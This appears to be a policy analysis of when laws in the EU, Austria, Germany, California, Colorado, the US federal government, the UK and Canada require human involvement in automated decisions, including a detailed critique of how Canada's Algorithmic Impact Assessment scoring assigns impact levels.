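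The Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, and sent the case back for review. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the Federal Administrative Court again found on 1 September 2025 that AMAS complied with the GDPR. This time it found that advisers were trained to assess a jobseeker's prospects independently, could correct the computed value, and always held a personal interview first.

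AMAS would thus resemble the third lender if advisers used their freedom to depart from the value, and the second if they usually left it alone. The findings about training and powers show what advisers were able to do, but not how often they would have corrected the value under time pressure, and the authority had stopped the system before its use became compulsory. The AMS gained little from its victory because it had already had to delete the AMAS data and the project is permanently over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

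### Explaining a score

Another Austrian case concerned what a scoring company must tell people. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information suggesting her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained the logic adequately. The agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had done enough.

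CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over one year, so that CK could check this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill,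 so that she could check whether the bill was really hers.

If the agency believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally refused access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

The explanation is meant to help people contest decisions under Article 22(3), but the Court gave judgment more than five years after CK won the 2019 ruling.

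The sum was also small, at €120 a year. The judgment does not establish that refusing such a contract is a similarly significant effect, because the court in Vienna had already assumed an automated decision under Article 22 in its questions. Later Austrian case law makes the threshold easier to reach. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held in June that the effect condition is also met if the automated result plays a decisive role in a decision about the person, such as one by a third party that received a credit report. It cited its own rulings of December 2025 and January 2026. If lower courts take this wording literally, proof that a decision relied on the automated result could replace proof of a severe effect, and the online shop's refusal of payment by invoice might meet the threshold.

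People who do not know whether the credit agency or the company using its score made the decision can complain about both. In September, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) decided a complaint against both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The digital rights group noyb represented the complainant.

### Germany's new scoring law

In 2024, the German government proposed a bill to replace section 31. The bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, expressly refers to the SCHUFA judgment. Parliament adopted a largely similar text in April 2026 as part of a law on consumer credit. The new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act was due to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to the legal affairs committee's report on the law, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

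Section 37a uses the exception for decisions authorised by national law. It covers both creating and using scores, which addresses the Wiesbaden judges' main doubt about section 31. In return, companies that rely on it may not calculate scores from:

- sensitive data;
- age, sex, name or data from social networks;
- payments into and out of bank accounts;
- addresses.

They also may not score children. On request, an agency must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weight of the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is, and who received it.

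People can contest a decision based on a score, give their view and have a human decide. The committee explained that each company is responsible only for the decisions it makes itself. In a case like OQ's, a SCHUFA employee would have to reconsider the score and a bank employee the refusal. This division is a sensible answer to the objection that agencies do not control loans, though the applicant may have to make two requests. The uncertainty about "draws strongly" remains, because the committee tied these rights to decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1).

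The committee expected the reviews to be cheap. It assumed that people make 8 million requests a year to about a dozen companies, that 5 per cent receive a result that is not positive, and that 5 per cent of those contest it. That gives 20,000 cases a year. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, about what three employees work in a year, and cost €170,000. The committee acknowledged that this estimate is very rough. Fifteen minutes is enough to spot a debt recorded under the wrong name, but probably not to reassess somebody's finances.

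Another provision of the same law applies whether the lender always follows the score or merely considers it, so it would protect customers of all three lenders in the example. Under the new section 30(6), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's official gazette, applicants for general consumer loans can demand human intervention whenever the credit check includes automated processing of personal data. They can obtain an explanation, give their view and have the lender review both the check and the decision. However, this right does not extend to ordinary mortgages, where a refusal may matter most, so mortgage applicants still have to rely on Article 22 and section 37a.

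Industry groups dislike the new restrictions. Bitkom (2026), which represents digital companies, argued before the law passed that section 37a failed to provide legal certainty and that the ban on address and account data would endanger fraud prevention. The committee replied in its report that fraud checks, such as comparing addresses in online shops, fall outside section 37a. In *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, the credit agency CRIF called the 2024 draft partly contrary to EU law. The SCHUFA judgment gives that argument some support, because it prohibits member states from fixing in advance how companies must balance their interests against people's rights. But such a law must include safeguards, and limits on the data are an obvious example. Members of the AfD party pointed out that the consent exception remains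 available, so lenders may offer better terms to customers who agree to the use of the prohibited data.

SCHUFA introduced a new scoring method in March 2026, before the law took effect. A pending case could affect credit agencies more than either the new method or the law. In September 2025 a court in Lübeck asked the Court of Justice whether businesses may send customer data to credit agencies in bulk without consent, according to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament. If the Court rules that they may not, agencies will have much less data for calculating scores.

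## Thresholds defined by a list of decisions

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether automated ride allocation significantly affects a driver, and Uber could not have predicted which view would prevail. A legislator can avoid this kind of dispute by naming subjects, such as credit, housing, employment and health care, and treating decisions about them as serious. The EU's AI Act does this with its list of high-risk uses.

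California, Colorado and the US federal government each have a list of this kind for automated decisions. Britain rewrote its rules at about the same time but kept an open standard.

### California's "significant decisions"

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) set out California's list in regulations under the state's consumer privacy law. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulations on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025). Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

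A "significant decision" is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or independent contracting opportunities, compensation for work, or health care. Financial services include check cashing and installment payment plans, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A housing decision does not count if it depends only on whether a home is vacant or the person has paid.

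The rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that, to count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can avoid the rules' duties by having such a person decide each case, so the rules encourage prior human approval without requiring it.

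If no human is involved in the decision, the business must tell people about the technology before using it and generally let them opt out. If someone opts out in time, a human must take part before the decision is made. Instead of an opt-out, the business may let people appeal to a human reviewer after the decision. Employers that use software only to assess whether applicants can do the job may not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, provided the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

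An earlier version, CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, and gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. This is close to the EU Court of Justice's test in SCHUFA. The draft would have covered the second of the three lenders described earlier, whose employees refuse 95 per cent of applicants with low scores. Under the final text, that lender is exempt if its employees really analyse each application.

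Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, fears that companies will claim a human is in control when somebody merely signs off on hundreds of automated decisions a day. The final definition should exclude such a person because they have no time to weigh other information. But to prove that they lack the time, the regulator would need to find out how the company's employees work.

### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

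Colorado passed an AI law in May 2024 that never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by xAI delays it. It drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

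Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a "consequential decision" is one that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for any of the following:

- education;
- employment;
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado;
- financial or lending services;
- insurance;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

A decision about prices or terms also counts if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access.

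Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is much broader than California's test. In the earlier example, the roughly 150 people who lost a loan at the third lender because of their score could ask that lender for a review under Colorado's law.

The review comes after the decision, and only if the outcome is adverse and the person asks. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and may not default to the software's output. These requirements define a real review more precisely than the GDPR does. But businesses need to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the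 duty.

The timing also weakens the right. A business must post a general notice before it uses the software, but it has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain how to request a review. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant on 1 March, the explanation may arrive on 31 March, after somebody else has moved into the flat. The tenant cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

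Exemptions remove much of what the list appears to cover. The list includes health care, but most of the law does not apply to health plans and Colorado hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The list also includes financial services, but fraud prevention is exempt, so a customer whose bank wrongly freezes an account for suspected fraud may have no right to a review under this law.

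### "High-impact" AI in the US federal government

The federal rules cover government agencies, not private businesses. *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is an instruction to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It combines an open standard with a list.

Under the open standard, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to credit, housing, employment and government services.

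The memorandum then lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include:

- identifying criminal suspects and informing decisions on bail or detention;
- diagnosing patients;
- deciding on federal benefits;
- hiring and dismissing federal employees;
- moving robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people;
- blocking protected speech.

An official can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not meet the definition, and the agency's chief AI officer can revisit that finding. An agency must also treat any unlisted use that meets the definition as high-impact.

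A high-impact use requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and suitable human oversight. Affected people must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". No provision requires a human to approve each decision before it takes effect. In a footnote to the official text, OMB explains that requiring approval would sometimes be impracticable, as when an automated safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for approval in such a case could allow an irreversible injury.

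M-25-21 remains in force, but agencies disagree about how much it covers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, considered other agencies "overly cautious" in applying the high-impact standard. In August, its director advised them in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that AI for screening résumés is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. The use remains high-impact if officials merely approve the software's output.

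This distinction is sensible but hard to apply. An official who reads a recommendation to reject someone before reading the application may find reasons to agree with it, and the file will still make the decision look independent. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. OPM could reply that requirements such as job-related selection criteria and accessibility apply in any case. But an agency that classifies a tool as not high-impact no longer has to do the memorandum's impact assessment, which might have shown how often officials simply agree with the software.

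Agencies can also exempt limited pilot programmes, and their chief AI officers can waive individual safeguards. To waive one, an officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Critics told FedScoop that the directive provides for no independent review or expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply to high-impact uses, but it is unclear who would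 enforce them.

### Britain's open standard

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. A "significant decision" is still one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and the rules still apply only if no human is meaningfully involved. The threshold is therefore almost the same as in the EU, but most decisions that meet it no longer have to fall under one of the three exceptions. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

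The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The small bank with thirty loan applications a week could therefore let software refuse applicants in Britain, even though its two loan officers have time to decide the applications themselves. A refused applicant could then ask for human intervention.

The main exception is for sensitive data. An organisation may use such data in a solely automated significant decision only if the person has given explicit consent, or if the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. Otherwise, a human must be involved before the decision. Because Britain's requirement for prior human involvement depends on the type of data, a decision that causes somebody to lose their home may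 need only later review if it uses no sensitive data.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected to Parliament that the change removes people's right to have a human meaningfully involved in making significant decisions about them, except when those decisions use sensitive data. Everyone's continuing ability to obtain human intervention, which the government can cite in reply, does not help people who never ask for it or whose loss a later review cannot repair.

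The Act has a separate version for the police, who may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, a human must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This is the only later review in the four laws that does not depend on a request or on the agency finding it appropriate.

Ministers in Britain could still create a list by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify whether a type of decision has a similarly significant effect. They could use this power to settle a doubtful case in advance or to remove a whole category of decisions from the safeguards.

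| Law | Status in December 2026 | Which decisions are serious | How much the software must contribute | When a human acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's regulations | Approved, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Those on listed subjects | It replaces human decision-making | Before, if the person opts out in time; after, if the business offers an appeal instead |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Signed, and due to apply from 1 January 2027 | Those on seven listed subjects | It materially influences the decision | After, on request |
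| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force | Those that meet an open definition, with 15 presumed categories | It is a principal basis for the decision | Agencies choose the oversight; review and appeal come after |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In force | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | No human is meaningfully involved | Usually after, on request; before, for many uses of sensitive data |

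None of the four definitions mentions reversibility. The federal list includes some uses that can cause irreversible harm, such as pretrial detention and the movement of dangerous machines, but it treats them the same way as a decision about a federal employee's pay.

### Predictability and its price

Lists are most useful to people who have to plan a system before anyone has complained about it. A ride-hailing company in California can see that the state's list includes compensation for independent contractors, so it doesn't have to guess whether a court would consider a driver's lost fares significant. But coverage depends on the exact wording. Colorado's employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a similar driver there might have no right to a review.

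A list also makes only part of the threshold predictable, because all three American instruments add a test of how much the software contributed to the decision. Businesses can argue about the meaning of "materially influence" or "principal basis" as easily as about the meaning of "similarly significant".

Lists also cover trivial decisions on the subjects they name. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example is a large Californian business, and its software refuses to let a customer pay for the jacket in four installments. This is a significant decision because installment plans are on the list. Yet the customer loses only about $5 worth of convenience, and a European regulator would probably put the refusal below the threshold. With the error rates and review cost assumed earlier, checking each refusal in advance would prevent an average of 5 cents of harm for about $10. The shop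 can avoid most of this expense by offering an appeal instead, because few customers will appeal over a jacket.

A list can also leave out decisions with severe effects, which is the more serious error. Suppose a storage company's software mistakes a family photograph for illegal material, closes the customer's account and deletes everything in it, including the only pictures of a child who has died. California's list does not cover this decision because it does not concern credit, housing, education, employment or health care. Colorado's list does not cover it either, and the state expressly excludes content moderation. Under Britain's open standard, the customer could argue that the permanent loss is similarly significant and demand human intervention. But the company would not have to provide it until after the deletion, when an employee could restore the account but not the pictures.

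A list that covers too many decisions mainly wastes staff time, and reviewing decisions after they are made limits that waste. A list that omits a grave decision can deny the affected person any review, which is a good reason to add an open standard for severe effects on subjects it doesn't list. M-25-21 does this, and also lets officials remove trivial uses from the presumption. Its weakness is that the agency that wants to use the software makes both judgments.

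## Canada's four impact levels

Canadian departments classify their own systems, as American agencies do when they judge whether their AI counts as high-impact, but the Canadian departments do it by filling in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishing the result. The score sets the impact level, and at Level III and above a human must make the final decision.

The directive's fourth review led to the 2025 amendments. The Government of Canada circulated a draft in November 2024, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date. The draft shows how the amendments rewrite the levels and the duties. The Secretariat later renumbered parts of the draft (the duty to consult lawyers moved from 6.3.10 to 6.3.12) and may have changed some of the wording.

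### Whom the directive binds

The directive covers automated decision systems, meaning any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, whether it is a short list of if-then rules or a neural network. The decision must be administrative, meaning that an official makes it under legal powers and it affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The affected party may be a business, a government employee or a foreign visa applicant, according to the Government of Canada's guide on scope.

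Systems used only for research and systems in a test environment are exempt. Under the draft, a system counts as live once its output affects real clients, even during beta testing, so a department can't avoid the assessment by calling its early decisions a trial.

The exemptions have narrowed. The 2021 text (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) did not apply to national security systems. The 2023 version drops that exemption but excludes seven agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. The 2024 draft removes that list. It applies to every institution under the government's Policy on Service and Digital, except those excluded by a statute, regulation or cabinet order. It only encourages other bodies to follow the same rules.

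### What the levels mean

Each level has a written definition that combines the size of the impact with its reversibility and duration. These are the definitions in the draft, with the score that leads to each level:

| Level | Size of the impact | Reversibility | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Easily reversible | Brief | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible | Short-term | 26–50% |
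| III | High | Difficult to reverse | Potentially ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible | Perpetual | 76–100% |

The impact may be on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health or economic interests, or on an ecosystem. The definitions also describe the system's setting and the data it uses. For example, a Level I system probably uses structured data that are not sensitive, while a Level IV system may use classified information.

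The definitions treat large effects as permanent and small ones as easy to undo. Size, reversibility and duration each have four grades, which makes 64 possible combinations, but the definitions describe only four of them. No level is defined for a moderate but irreversible effect, or for a very large effect that an official can fully undo the next day.

In the earlier 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defined each level by the size of the impact, then added that such decisions "will often lead to" effects of a certain reversibility and duration. The word "often" allowed for exceptions. The draft combines size, reversibility and duration in a single description, which reads better but makes it harder to assign a level when they don't match.

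An older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explaining the questionnaire presented reversibility and expected duration as the criteria that distinguish the levels. The current page, dated May 2026, mentions them as two factors among several, together with the system's context and the risk of its data. The current explanation is more accurate because the score has always depended on many other factors.

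### The duties at each level

The table lists the main duties in the draft. An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a programme, and a deputy head is a department's top civil servant.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | As at Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | As at Level III |
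| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As at Level I | The notice also directs people to a published explanation | As at Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation of a refusal or regulatory action | As at Level II | As at Level II |
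| Approval before use | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The amendments add the most requirements at the lowest impact levels. The draft requires notice, staff training and approval for Level I systems, none of which the 2023 text required. It also specifies that people must be involved in quality assurance at Levels I and II and must be able to override the software, whereas the 2023 text simply allowed decisions without direct human involvement.

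The biggest change for the person affected comes between Levels II and III. At Level II, software may refuse a benefit on its own. The client then receives information on how to challenge the refusal and an explanation of the main factors behind it, which may include the weights the system gave them. The challenge process is effectively a later review, and the draft requires it to be timely, effective and easy to access. At Level III, the software can only make a recommendation, and an official must make the decision before the client is told anything. How much the official's involvement changes outcomes depends on what the official does with the recommendation.

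Level IV adds a second expert reviewer to the Level III requirements and moves approval of the whole system up to a committee of ministers, but it requires no further human involvement in individual cases.

### How the score works

A department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas with these maximum scores:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
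|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The department first adds up the system's risk points to get the raw impact score. A system with 94 points, for example, has 56 per cent of the maximum of 169.

The department then adds up its mitigation points, to a maximum of 77. It can earn 10 through consultations and 67 through measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as audit trails, a recourse process and the removal of names from data. If it earns at least 62 points (80 per cent of the maximum, rounded up), it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

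The deduction would reduce the score from 94 points, or 56 per cent, to 79.9 points, or 47 per cent. The percentage band determines the impact level, so the deduction would move the system from Level III, where a human must make the final decision, to Level II, where the software may decide alone.

The published bands leave small gaps, such as the one between 50 and 51 per cent. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole number, Level III begins at 86 points. The deduction for strong mitigation then moves every system with a raw score from 86 to 100 down to Level II. A department could earn this deduction without consulting anybody, because the 67 points for other measures are enough.

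There is a case for rewarding good practice, because an accurate system with clean data and a working appeals process makes fewer mistakes, and its officials find more of them. Under the earlier formula for the value of a review, a lower chance of error makes prior approval worth less. But the harm from an error that does slip through stays the same. De-identifying the data, for example, protects an applicant's privacy but doesn't restore a job that went to somebody else while the appeal was pending.

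### The two questions on reversibility and duration

The department answers question 8.9 in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) by rating the impacts of the decision as "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" or "irreversible". Question 8.10 is about how long the impacts could last, with four answers from "most likely to be brief" to "most impacts are perpetual". The department must then explain why it chose these answers.

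The first question is well put, because it concerns the impacts and not the decision itself, which an official can almost always reverse.

The second question is less useful for rare but grave harms. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a year. The effects of 9,990 fade within a week, and each of the other ten permanently ruins someone's life. The answer "Most impacts are perpetual" would be false. The department could choose the next answer down, that impacts "can last years", or argue that the effects are most likely to be brief. It must also give one answer to each question for the whole system, however much the effects differ between applicants.

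The questions on reversibility and duration can add only a little to the total score. The Secretariat's page gives maximum points for each area but not for each question. The points for each answer are in the tool's open source code, where the Government of Canada includes them in the answer's name, so choosing "item1-3" adds three points. If the impact area's 52 points were split evenly over its 20 questions, each question would be worth 2.6 points. Reversibility and duration would then account for 5.2 of the 169 points, or about 3 per cent. This is only an estimate, but the share would be small even if the two questions were worth more than average. At 4 points each, they would make up about 5 per cent of the maximum, and at 10 points each, nearly four times the average, they would make up less than 12 per cent.

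So the difference between "reversible" and "irreversible" probably changes a system's score by a few percentage points at most, which matters only for a system just below a boundary.

### A Level II system with irreversible effects

Irreversible effects do not guarantee a human decision, as the maximum scores show. A system with the maximum score on every impact question, including those on reversibility and duration, and on the type of decision has 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is Level II. To reach Level III, it needs another 26 points from the project, system, algorithm and data areas, or 41 if the department has earned the deduction.

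In a hypothetical case, a passport office uses a simple rule-based program to screen urgent requests from citizens who want to visit a dying relative abroad. The program rejects a woman's request because she typed her flight date in the wrong format. She appeals, and an official overturns the refusal four days later, but her father died on the second day.

The office's answers might produce the following scores. The maximums are real and the office's points are assumed.

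| Risk area | Maximum | Passport office | With data from other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 39 | 39 |
| Data | 55 | 16 | 30 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 80 | 94 |
| Percentage | 100% | 47% | 56% |
| Level | | II | III |

The office honestly answered "irreversible", and the program received three quarters of the available impact points. It is still at Level II because it is simple, the office built it and it uses little data. At that level, no official has to look at the refusal before the woman receives it.

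In the last column, the office connects the program to several other agencies' records, which adds 14 data points. This raises the system to Level III, so an official must decide. The woman would lose the same visit in either case. If the office then earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls back to 47 per cent and an official no longer has to decide.

The questionnaire's designers could defend this result. A simple program with few data sources has fewer chances for error and is easier to check. A threshold based only on the worst outcome would require a human decision in almost every system, since nearly any government decision can do lasting damage to somebody. The score also measures risks largely unrelated to one person's loss, such as leaks of personal information, and departments ought to manage those too.

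This is a good reason to ask about data and algorithms, but it does not justify adding the points together. A harm that is a hundred times worse makes the expected loss from an error a hundred times greater, but the impact area can contribute at most 52 points. The other five areas are worth 117 points, or 69 per cent of the total, so a system could in theory reach Level III with no impact points. Requiring at least Level III for any system with high and irreversible impacts would solve the passport office's problem without changing any weights.

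### When the score and the definition disagree

The passport program's score places it at Level II, which covers moderate effects that are likely reversible, although its actual effects are closer to Level IV. The directive goes by the score. Paragraph 6.1.2 requires a department to apply the duties "as determined by the Algorithmic Impact Assessment", and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also explains in a guide to peer review that the score determines the level. The draft has no clause that raises a system's level because its effects fit a higher definition.

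The definitions therefore describe a typical system at each level, which is why a Level II decision is defined as one that will "likely" have moderate and reversible effects. A department can determine its duties from the percentage alone.

This keeps the rule predictable, but no one is required to check whether the result makes sense. A department may choose to add a human to the process. It must also consult its lawyers at the concept stage, and they may point out that administrative law requires more procedural fairness for a grave decision than the questionnaire does. But the department can change the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

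The woman at the passport office could challenge the refusal, but she would probably fail if she argued only that the program deserved a higher level. In *Directive*, a legal article that uses the Canadian directive as its example, Mabkhout describes such instruments as important guides to official discretion that are not truly legally binding. She would do better to argue that the procedure was unfair, using the published assessment as evidence that the office knew the effects were irreversible and let the software decide anyway.

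### The published assessments

Departments publish their results on the Open Government Portal, which holds at least 18 assessments. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) published 11 of these, which cover visitor visas, work and study permits, spousal sponsorship, passports and emergency travel from Ukraine. Others concern disability benefits for veterans and a pilot project in government hiring. The border agency has assessed a smartphone app that uses facial recognition.

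Eighteen is a small number for a directive that applies to every institution under the Policy on Service and Digital, with few exceptions. Many departments may have no such system, and older systems are outside the scope, so the number doesn't prove that departments are ignoring the rule. But compliance is hard to check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat received 20 submissions during the third review, and participants asked for a public register of automated decision systems. The government has since released an early version of a register of its AI systems. According to the OECD, officials assembled it from the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, so the assessments alone were evidently incomplete. Some of the additional systems may need no assessment because they make no decisions about anybody.

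The distribution of assessments across the four levels is also hard to establish, because the portal's listings do not show the level and a reader has to open each assessment to find it. Three of the immigration department's entries, including the one on facial recognition for passports, list a peer review among their keywords. This suggests that they are at Level II or higher, since Level I does not require peer review.

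One confirmed Level I system helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this machine-learning model list 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points on an older version of the questionnaire. The mitigation score earned no deduction, so the final score remained 30. The process gives priority to active claims, and if a client asks about a file, officers go ahead with the recalculation. A client whose file waits too long may be short of money for a while, but back pay can make up for most of that, so the effect is largely reversible, as the definitions assume for a low-level system.

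### How the work permit model decides

The immigration department's model for International Experience Canada, a programme that lets young people from partner countries work in Canada temporarily, divides the decision on each application between software and officers. Applicants must be eligible, meaning they meet the programme's conditions, and admissible, meaning nothing, such as a serious criminal record, bars them from Canada.

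The Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes how the model sorts applications. Those it selects receive a positive eligibility assessment automatically, and an officer then assesses admissibility manually. The rest go through the ordinary process, in which officers assess both eligibility and admissibility.

The software can therefore find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can find someone ineligible. This removes the most obvious danger, that a machine will turn people away. An applicant whom the model wrongly finds eligible benefits from the error, and one it wrongly fails to select still gets a human decision, but later.

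The delay can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the model approves the eligibility of 600, and the other 400 wait for an officer. One of the 400 has a job offer that expires in 60 days. If the automated queue takes 30 days and the ordinary one takes 90, she loses the job because the model didn't select her, even though no official or computer refused her application and she is eventually approved. The 2025 questionnaire allows for such cases by asking what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and whether missing out on the tool could harm anyone.

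The same department has used this design for other applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a project that sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada, including recent graduates, and makes positive eligibility decisions on some of them. A more recent model does the same for study permit extensions. When the department released that model's assessment in November 2025, Immigration News Canada, a trade publication, reported that these extensions took an average of 162 days to process. With waits that long, automation that frees officers for difficult cases may well prevent more harm than it causes.

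The impact level determines how much of an automated decision an officer must recheck. At Level II, the officer can accept the automated finding on eligibility and look only at admissibility. At Level III, the draft requires a human to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, so an officer would have to consider eligibility as well. If that took ten minutes per application, rechecking the 600 automated approvals would take 100 hours, and the department would lose much of the benefit of the model. Officers would spend that time on applicants the system had already approved, while the 400 who might suffer from the delay waited longer.

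### Departments score their own systems

The department that wants to use a system also answers the questions that determine its impact level. This gives the department a reason to score the system low, because at Level III an official must make every decision and the head of the department must approve the system. The incentive is strongest just above the Level III threshold, where milder answers to two or three questions are enough to avoid both requirements.

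If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat instructs it to select the option with the lowest score. A team that has never studied whether its system's effects are reversible is therefore told to give the same answer as a team that has found that they are. A safeguard against serious harm should instead assign the highest score to unknowns, because ignorance about a harm is a reason for more caution and a high score would give departments a reason to find out.

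Departments can also use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* as many times as they need during a project, according to its start page. The purpose is sensible, since a team that sees a high score early can still choose a safer design. But a team can repeat the assessment to find out which answers keep its project at Level II, and the directive requires it to publish only the final results.

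The department chooses and contacts its own outside peer reviewers, according to the French edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's peer review guide (2025). The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from another government institution, a university, a civil society organisation or a private contractor. For the International Experience Canada model, data scientists at the foreign ministry did the review, using documents that the immigration department supplied. Such a review can catch an inconsistent answer but is less likely to catch a harm that the documents leave out. Level I systems get no peer review, so if a department understates a system's impact and scores it at Level I, no peer reviewer will check that score.

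*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which the AI safety non-profit AIGS Canada submitted to the fourth review, describes critical gaps in the oversight of advanced AI. The group asked for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compared these measures to the safeguards in nuclear power and aviation. Such a standard would be excessive for a program that extends study permits, but it is reasonable for a Level IV system, which by definition may do very large and permanent harm.

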